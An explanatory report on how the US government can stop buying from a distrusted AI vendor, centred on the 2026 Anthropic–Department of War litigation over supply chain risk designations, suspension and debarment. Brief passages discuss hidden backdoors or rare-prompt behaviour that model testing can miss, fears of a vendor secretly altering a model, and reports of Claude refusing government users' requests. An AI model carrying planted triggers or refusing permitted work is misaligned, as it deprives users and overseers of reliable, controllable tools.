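# When a government distrusts an AI vendor: non-renewal, suspension, debarment and supply chain risk designation

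## Background: four ways to stop buying from an AI vendor, and the dispute over Claude

A government agency may stop trusting an AI vendor because it doubts the company's honesty, the security of its product, or its willingness to let officials use the product as they see fit. US law gives the agency four main options. It can let the contract end. It can suspend the vendor, which bars the company from new federal contracts during an investigation. It can debar the vendor, which bars the company for a fixed period after a formal finding. Or it can designate the vendor a supply chain risk, which removes the company's products from government systems, and from contractors' work on those systems, on security grounds.

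The main test of these choices for an AI company is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Department), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice on the same day, under two statutes, and two federal courts then reached opposite results.

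### The four responses

The simplest way to stop buying is non-renewal, which means letting a contract run out, or declining an option to extend it, without any finding against the vendor. An agency that wants to stop sooner can use termination for convenience, a contractual right that lets the US government end a contract early even if the vendor is not at fault. Either way, the vendor can still bid for the next contract, including one with the same agency.

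Suspension is a temporary, government-wide bar on new contracts while officials investigate. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, requires adequate evidence, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief that something occurred. A typical case is a vendor under investigation for fraud.

Debarment is a government-wide bar for a fixed period, generally no more than three years. An official must first find that the vendor is not presently responsible, meaning the government cannot now trust it to perform honestly and competently. Most debarments require a preponderance of the evidence, which is proof that a fact is more likely true than not. The vendor gets notice and a chance to answer before the official decides.

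A supply chain risk designation is a security finding that somebody might exploit a vendor's products to spy on, sabotage or disrupt government systems. Officials use it to keep those products out. Two statutes grant this power. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), which grew out of a 2010 act, gives it to the Department of War and covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), enacted in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives it to agency heads generally and covers information technology more broadly, according to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

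Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires notice to the vendor and a chance to respond before the decision, but the agency head can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Section 3252 requires neither, only consultation inside the Department and notice to committees of Congress.

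| Response | Who decides | What it covers | Who else must comply | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal or termination for convenience | The buying agency's contracting officials | One contract | Nobody | No bar; the vendor can bid again at once |
| Suspension | An agency's suspending official | New contracts across the executive branch | Prime contractors, for most larger subcontracts | While an investigation or legal case runs; generally 18 months at most if no case begins |
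| Debarment | An agency's debarring official | New contracts across the executive branch | Prime contractors, for most larger subcontracts | A fixed period, generally up to three years |
| Designation under Section 3252 | The Secretary of Defense | The Department's purchases for national security systems | Contractors supplying those systems | No fixed term; stands until the Department withdraws it or a court sets it aside |
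| Designation under Section 4713 | The head of the agency concerned | That agency's purchases of information technology | Contractors that would use the vendor in work for that agency | No fixed term; stands until the agency withdraws it or a court sets it aside |

Debarment therefore covers more buyers than a designation does, but it is temporary. A designation has no end date and also applies when other companies use the vendor's products in their government work. None of these powers covers a contractor's unrelated private business, so a shipbuilder may run its own payroll on software from a debarred or designated vendor.

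### Why a language model is hard to check

Distrust of a vendor is harder to resolve when the product is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from massive quantities of text and uses them to answer requests. An engineer can read the source code of ordinary software and trace what it will do with a given input. A language model's behaviour comes from a vast set of numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can work out from those weights how it will answer every possible request. Buyers therefore test samples of its behaviour by running prompts that imitate the intended work and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. The Department and outside cloud providers do this for each new version of Claude before it goes into use, and the California court found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. Once a version is running on Department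 systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it off, and it stays fixed until a later version replaces it entirely. The tests can miss a fault that appears on a few rare prompts, or a behaviour that somebody planted to appear only on those prompts. The Department conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company that trains the next version.

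### How the dispute began

The Department was already familiar with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Department's work.

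Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick out a target and launch a strike on its own. According to the California court, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these prohibitions on the Department's systems and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

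In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services.

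The Department had practical worries as well as an objection of principle. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a remark to one of the Department's software vendors. The D.C. Circuit considered these worries substantial. The majority noted that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

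The California court took a milder view of the same episodes. It attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department, before any designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation.

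### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he said, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

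One of the two threats treats the company as a danger to keep out, while the other treats it as a supplier the country cannot do without. They are in tension but not strictly contradictory, because a buyer can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, and may distrust it more for that reason. The California court nonetheless counted the combination as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

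Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. That ban was far broader than the two designation statutes, since it covered business unrelated to the government.

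Other agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, pulled Anthropic's models from its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

The formal documents for the designation came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic could alter or disable its model, that the model might hide biases or backdoors, and that the company had turned hostile by taking the negotiations to the press. On 3 March Hegseth signed the determination under Section 3252. He made a second determination that day under Section 4713, according to the D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*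 (2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Section 3252 letter made the exclusion immediate and permanent, and gave the company thirty days to appeal.

The Department's Chief Information Officer then issued a memorandum, which the California court dates to 5 March. It gave every part of the Department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extended the prohibition to all current and future contracts with defence companies.

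More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers soon contacted it with worries about being associated with the company, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Department, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government offered nothing to rebut these estimates. Clearinghouse, an online archive of litigation, notes in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that as of September 2026 Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received the supply chain risk designation.

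### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while the rest of the dispute belonged in a district court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation until judgment. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the Section 4713 designation. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's page on the appeals case, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against court supervision of military AI purchasing during an active conflict.

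On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department on Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that the statute concerns sabotage and similar threats, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the petition rests on the lack of any process before the designation and on the evidence of retaliation.

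That petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No report of a decision had appeared by early December. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in October. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

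The two results are compatible because they concern separate decisions. The government itself told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Judge Lin threw out the Section 3252 designation, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings and the other agencies' orders carrying out the president's directive. The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The California injunction never required the Department to buy from Anthropic.

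According to Constantin, by September the Department's chief technology officer was saying that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. But in April, while the Department was defending the designations in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, itself part of the Department, was beginning to use it.

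### Three positions

One view is that a government in the Department's place should have ended the contract and done nothing more. Even Judge Lin, who ruled against the Department, treated its freedom to choose its own AI supplier as beyond dispute. Amodei had also offered to help with the handover.

Others would allow a wider exclusion, but only through suspension or debarment. An official would have to make factual findings against the vendor, the vendor could respond to them, and the exclusion would expire.

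The remaining position is that officials should use a security designation and courts should defer to their judgment. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argues for this in its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold, change or attach conditions to critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

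## The case for ending the contract and doing no more

A company that no longer trusts a supplier can take its business elsewhere without proving that its distrust is justified, and the US government can usually do the same by ending the contract. The agency makes no finding and gives the vendor no official label, while companies that use the vendor's products carry on as before. An agency that only wants to stop buying from a vendor therefore seldom needs a more severe measure.

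The classic statement of this freedom is the Supreme Court's decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had set minimum wages for steelmakers that sold to the government, and several of them sued, arguing that she had misread the law. The Court held that they had no legal right to government business and so could not challenge her decision in court. It said the government, like a private firm, may determine "those with whom it will deal" and set the terms. Congress and the courts have since narrowed this freedom. Agencies must generally hold open competitions, and a losing bidder can challenge the award. But an agency still has no general duty to buy again from a supplier whose contract has ended.

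In the Anthropic dispute, Judge Lin noted in her March 2026 injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Department could stop using Claude and find a vendor that would allow all lawful uses. Her August judgment, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), also left the Department free to end its contracts by lawful means.

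The circumstances also favoured simply ending the contract, since Amodei had offered to help with the handover and the Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. In his post, the president nonetheless threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

A designation does give the government leverage that letting a contract expire does not. In her D.C. Circuit dissent, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Some officials may welcome that pressure because they regard an "all lawful uses" term as essential. But the government can already insist on that term by refusing to buy without it.

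### How an agency leaves, and what the vendor can claim

Letting an option lapse is the least visible way for the government to end a contract. Many federal contracts run for a base year followed by optional years that only the government can activate, so if the contracting officer does nothing, the contract ends. The vendor keeps what it has earned but has no claim to the later years unless it can prove that the officer acted in bad faith or abused the discretion the contract gave.

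When the government ends a contract early through termination for convenience, it owes the vendor money. For commercial products, it pays the share of the price for the work done, plus reasonable charges that the termination caused. Under other fixed-price contracts, it generally pays the vendor's costs, a reasonable profit on completed work and settlement expenses. It does not pay the profit the vendor expected from the rest of the contract. A vendor that disputes the amount files a claim with the contracting officer, and can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Contesting the decision to terminate is much harder, because courts presume that officials act in good faith and require strong evidence to the contrary.

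Anthropic's $200 million award was an "other transaction", a kind of agreement that Congress lets the Department use for prototypes, outside most of the usual purchasing rules. The standard termination clause does not apply automatically, so the notice period, final payment and handling of disputes depend on the agreement's terms. Such agreements commonly let the government end them at short notice, paying for milestones reached or costs already incurred. The $200 million was a ceiling, and Anthropic would have had no claim to the unspent part.

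Accounts differ on whether the Department ever ended its contracts with Anthropic. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order, as reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Department had cancelled them. In California, the government later argued that Anthropic needed no injunction, partly because nobody had terminated its federal contracts. Judge Lin replied that her March injunction was the reason nobody had done so.

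An agency can also remove a vendor from its purchasing schedules, the catalogues of pre-negotiated terms that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the whole government. Either side can ordinarily cancel a schedule contract on 30 days' notice. The vendor is still paid for orders it has filled, but it loses its place in the catalogue, which is its easiest route to new customers. In March, the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered a similar removal from the lists and marketplaces its offices use to buy technology.

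Under the standard clause, a stop-work order pauses work for up to 90 days, after which the agency must lift it, terminate the contract or agree an extension with the contractor. If work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and money to make up for the delay. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

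Officials can do all of this without a hearing, but their reason must still be lawful. The government said the agencies that dropped Claude after the president's post were doing "internal IT housekeeping". The California court rejected that description for eight civilian agencies and the Department, because they had issued orders to carry out an unlawful directive and Anthropic could no longer seek their business. It ruled for the government on five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the record showed only interim steps. An agency is therefore legally safer dropping a product on its own judgement than on instruction.

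### Exit terms written for AI

Since 2025 the government has added terms to its AI contracts that affect who pays when it ends them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and candour about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into the model's answers. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

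The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, agencies must make compliance material to payment. They can ask a vendor for documents such as its acceptable use policy and a model summary, but should avoid demanding the model's weights.

An agency that terminates a contract for convenience bears the cost of doing so. The order's decommissioning rule lets the agency pass that cost to the vendor, but only if it shows a breach, which brings back the argument over fault that termination for convenience avoids. The rule would not have fitted the Anthropic dispute, because that dispute was about what the Department could do with Claude, while the order deals with political slant and allows exceptions for national security systems.

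Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) dates the tension between the Defense Department and AI developers over the scope of use to the last quarter of 2025, shortly before Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language in its contracts. In March 2026, GSA published for comment a draft clause for its schedules, which civilian agencies also use. The clause would license the government to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and bar the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It is unclear whether GSA has adopted a final version.

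Clear terms of this kind make it easier for an agency to end a contract and do no more. A vendor that cannot accept them does not bid or loses the renewal, and the agency does not need to judge the vendor's character.

They do not resolve every kind of distrust, though. In a filing last summer, the Department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance, whatever the contract allowed. Signing a clause would not remove that fear, but ending the contract largely would, because a deployed version of Claude does not change and a former customer does not install new ones. However, Anthropic could also reach the Department's systems through other parties.

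### Claude inside other companies' products

Ending a contract affects only the company that signed it. Much of the Department's access to Claude came through other firms. It used Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors supplied products with Claude built in. If the Department had only let its own agreement with Anthropic expire, all of those products could have stayed in place and received new versions. The Department argued this in a California court, saying that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor.

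The California court answered that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in the memorandum justifying the designation, so the Department was offering a reason it had not relied on at the time. The court added that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to cover the problem. A prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government, generally cannot sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a firm that an agency has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain why such tools would not be enough.

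The criticism of the Department over the memorandum is fair. The $45,000 rule is weak support for ending the contract and doing no more, because it takes effect only after an agency has begun a more severe procedure. The rule also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor that builds the ordinary commercial version of Claude into its software could probably claim the exemption.

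A better answer is for the Department to require that any AI model in a product it buys from a prime contractor come with permission for all lawful uses. Contractors would then have to replace Claude or persuade Anthropic to relax its terms. The requirement would apply to every developer, and Anthropic could meet it at any time. A clause that named only Anthropic would be riskier because it could amount to de facto debarment, which means shutting a vendor out of government work without using the debarment procedure.

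This approach is slow, however. The Department would have to find out where contractors use Claude and amend existing contracts, and contractors could ask for more money. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that burden as a good reason to go further. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. At argument in May, the same judges had asked whether the Department could have ended the relationship in a less intrusive way. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Rao seemed reluctant to second-guess the Department on security risks.

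The need for a clean break is the most serious objection to simply ending the contract, because it applies even if Anthropic's intentions were good. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because the 180-day removal period gave the government enough time to ask the main contractors where they used Claude and to amend the most sensitive contracts first.

The break also caused problems for contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Giving them up would go well beyond what Section 4713 requires.

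### When non-renewal hides a punishment

An agency that does not have to give reasons can also hide a bad one. If an official lets a contract lapse because the vendor criticised the government, the file may show only that the contract expired.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who then voted to end his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, even where the government could have ended the contract for no reason. It adapted the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher over a letter to a newspaper.

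Under that method, now known as the Pickering balance, the contractor must show that the speech concerned a public matter and helped cause the termination. The government can still win if it proves that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interest in running its operations well outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking.

*Umbehr* covered only contractors who already had a relationship with the government, and left open whether new bidders have the same protection. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, has since applied the balance to an official's refusal to award contracts and to a school district's decision to stop taking pupils to a historical farm after its owner posted offensive tweets. A decision not to buy can therefore be illegal, but the agency has more latitude than when it regulates the public.

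Government counsel seemed to want even more latitude. At the California hearing, the judge asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and counsel declined to answer yes or no. The court considered it settled that this would be a violation.

Judge Lin held, however, that the Pickering balance did not apply to Anthropic. It covers the government's use of its power as a contracting party, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. The president's order and Hegseth's ban went much further, and officials had also denounced the company in public, in her view to frighten other AI companies and contractors. She classed these actions as an exercise of sovereign power, the power to regulate the public at large. Government counsel conceded that the balance does not extend beyond maintaining or ending contracts. Judge Lin's reasoning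 favours only ending the contract, because the Department could then have claimed the more lenient test.

Judge Lin added that Anthropic would win under either test. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had repeatedly cited its public statements in his memorandum as grounds for distrust. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Department vetted the company and praised its product. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, but she found that it had not proved this. She concluded that accepting the terms would not have protected the company, because the Department had said it feared Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said.

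The D.C. Circuit majority read the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints its First Amendment analysis. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still given it a large award. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Department kept negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only when the company refused the contract term. The majority gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, which it read as still addressing that refusal. Judge Henderson would have decided the case on the statute and did not reach the First Amendment question.

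The timeline is good evidence that the Department was not punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. It is weaker evidence on whether officials were punishing the company for making this dispute public, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the company's refusal and its public criticism. Michael's memorandum helps Anthropic on that point, since he listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

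Judge Lin's inference from the Department's fear of tampering is weaker. Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March, which suggests that accepting the terms would have mattered. Judge Lin also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban, which the D.C. Circuit did not, so the two courts were not judging the same conduct.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speech, but that remarks by Trump and Hegseth come close to admitting that speech was part of the grievance. By that reasoning, the Department could have ended the contract over the refusal alone with little constitutional risk, provided its officials had kept their complaints to the contract.

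Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. Routinely ending contracts without explanation could have the same effect and would leave less evidence.

The government can also use the freedom that *Perkins* describes to threaten other companies. Judge Lin cited the case to show why Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic had force even though no statute supported it. The Department could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to sign new contracts with any firm that ignored it. Such a firm would have had no finding to contest, and to win in court it would have had to prove the Department's motive without a written record of it.

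## The case for suspension and debarment, with their procedural protections

Supporters of debarment want any exclusion that extends beyond a single contract to be on the record, because an unwritten ban gives the vendor nothing to contest. They argue that shutting a company out of one agency after another is in effect a sanction, whatever officials call it, and that the government already has a fair procedure for imposing one.

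In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations argued to the D.C. Circuit that the Department had in effect debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires. They added that the purchasing rules Congress wrote protect nobody if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding.

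Administrative law gives the premise some support. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "sanction" broadly enough to include most official restrictions on a company. Section 558 bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under that section as well as on the grounds already described.

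### The procedure in Subpart 9.4

The rules on suspension and debarment are in Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government is rewriting. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, released a model replacement for all of Part 9 on 21 August 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Agencies adopt such models through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified text, and GSA's took effect on 3 November 2025. According to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the models. The Council formally proposed the new Part 9 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule.

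The codified text remains the common reference point, though a company facing exclusion should check the wording its agency has adopted. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), in the edition effective from 13 March 2026, lets officials suspend or debar only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". Even when a company has clearly done something on the list of causes, the suspending and debarring official can decide that exclusion is unnecessary.

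A conviction or civil judgment can justify debarment if it concerns fraud in a public contract, bid-rigging, bribery, false statements or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity. Without one, the official generally needs a preponderance of the evidence. The grounds then include unpaid federal taxes above $10,000, knowingly concealing a significant overpayment, and a serious breach of a government contract, such as a wilful failure to perform. A catch-all covers "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the company's present responsibility.

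The process starts with a notice of proposed debarment, which must identify the conduct and the cause in enough detail for the company to respond. The company then has 30 days to reply in writing, in person or through a representative. A general denial does not put the facts in dispute, so the company has to offer specific facts that contradict the notice.

If the reply raises a genuine dispute over material facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or judgment, the agency must hold a fuller proceeding. The company can bring a lawyer, present documents and witnesses, and confront the agency's witnesses. The official must then use written findings of fact in reaching a decision. If the official delegates the fact-finding, they can reject the resulting findings only after determining that they are arbitrary or clearly erroneous. If the material facts are not in dispute, a decision is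 normally due within 45 days after the record closes.

These steps protect the company less than they seem to, because once an official issues a notice of proposed debarment, agencies cannot award the company new contracts unless an agency head finds a compelling reason. The FAR Council revised much of the subpart in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025), a rule that took effect on 17 January 2025. According to the Federal Register, commenters on the rule objected to the immediate exclusion because officials could already use suspension in urgent cases. Their objection was sound, because the current text lets an official obtain most of the effect of a suspension without finding that immediate action is necessary.

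Once the official has established a cause, the company has the burden of showing that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The regulation lists 17 factors for the official to weigh, including whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated with investigators, disciplined those responsible and fixed its controls, how widespread the wrongdoing was, and whether managers tolerated it. An official can therefore decline to debar a company that did something seriously wrong but has since reformed.

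Suspension is quicker than debarment and needs less proof. The official must have adequate evidence of a listed cause and must conclude that immediate action is necessary to protect the government while an investigation or legal case continues. Officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates the important allegations. An indictment is enough evidence by itself. The company receives notice when the suspension takes effect and then has 30 days to oppose it. If legal proceedings have not begun within 12 months, the suspension must end unless an assistant attorney general asks for an extension of up to six months. Once proceedings have begun, the suspension can last until they finish.

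The length of a debarment should match the seriousness of its cause, with a usual limit of three years. In setting it, the official must consider any time the company has already spent suspended. To extend the debarment, the official must repeat the procedure and cannot rely only on the original facts. The company can ask for an earlier end by showing, for example, that it has new owners or managers. Procurement law in Britain and the European Union also limits how long most exclusions can last.

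Agencies can continue existing contracts with a suspended or debarred company unless the agency head directs otherwise, but they ordinarily cannot add work or exercise options. An agency that still needs the company can keep dealing with it if it records compelling reasons. The suspending or debarring official can also limit the exclusion to one division or one type of product, so a company could in principle be barred from selling AI models to the government but still sell it other things.

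### Settling instead of excluding

Many cases can end without debarment. In an administrative agreement, the company accepts conditions and the official closes the matter. The conditions usually include stronger internal controls, training and regular reports, sometimes with an outside monitor. A company can also accept a voluntary exclusion, which applies across the government for a set period.

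Boeing's suspension shows how these procedures work together. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units after finding that the company had obtained documents belonging to Lockheed Martin, its rival for a rocket contract. The suspension lasted about 20 months. It could exceed the usual 18-month limit because prosecutors had already charged two former Boeing employees. The Air Force granted waivers to buy launches it needed, and lifted the suspension in March 2005 after Boeing agreed to tighter compliance measures and oversight.

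The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee coordinates agencies' suspension and debarment work and reports on it to Congress. Its reports for the fiscal years around 2020 counted several hundred suspensions and more than a thousand debarments a year, compared with dozens of administrative agreements. Many of the cases involve individuals or small firms, so the totals are a poor guide to how officials would treat a large AI company. They do show that agencies use debarment routinely and have staff experienced in it.

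An agreement could suit an AI vendor better than exclusion. The company could promise to tell the agency before changing how a model handles certain requests, give outside testers access to each new version, or guarantee support during a handover. But Anthropic and the Department were already bargaining over terms when the Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and a debarment official could not have settled their disagreement about who decides how the military uses Claude.

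### How courts built the protections

The protections began largely as court rulings. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the D.C. Circuit invalidated a five-year ban that the Commodity Credit Corporation, an arm of the Department of Agriculture that trades in crops, had imposed on a trading company and its principals. The agency had accused them of misusing official inspection certificates, but it had no published standards, brought no specific charges and held no hearing. Judge Warren Burger, later chief justice, accepted that nobody has a right to a government contract, but reasoned that the government cannot act arbitrarily when it singles out a company and damages its business. *Perkins*, by contrast, had concerned wage terms for a whole industry. Burger required published standards, notice of specific charges, an opportunity to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and written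 findings.

In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the Navy had suspended a ship repair firm that it suspected of giving gratuities to government personnel. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Navy could suspend a firm before giving it a hearing if it had adequate evidence, which the court compared to the probable cause needed for an arrest or a search warrant. This standard requires more than uncorroborated suspicion but much less than proof at trial. The court thought a company could wait about a month without a hearing. A longer suspension required specific notice and ordinarily a chance to rebut the charges, although the government could withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security or a prosecution.

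Officials can also damage a company without formally suspending or debarring it. Old Dominion Dairy supplied milk products to American bases in Asia and did almost all its business with the government. One contracting officer, relying on an audit, decided that the company lacked integrity, and another followed. The company learned of the accusation only after it had lost the contracts. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have had notice and a chance to reply, though not a full trial-type hearing. The ruling is an early application of what courts now call stigma-plus, the doctrine that a damaging official label triggers due process when it also takes away a legal right or status. The D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine again in August 2026 in favour of Hesai, a company on the Department's list of Chinese military companies.

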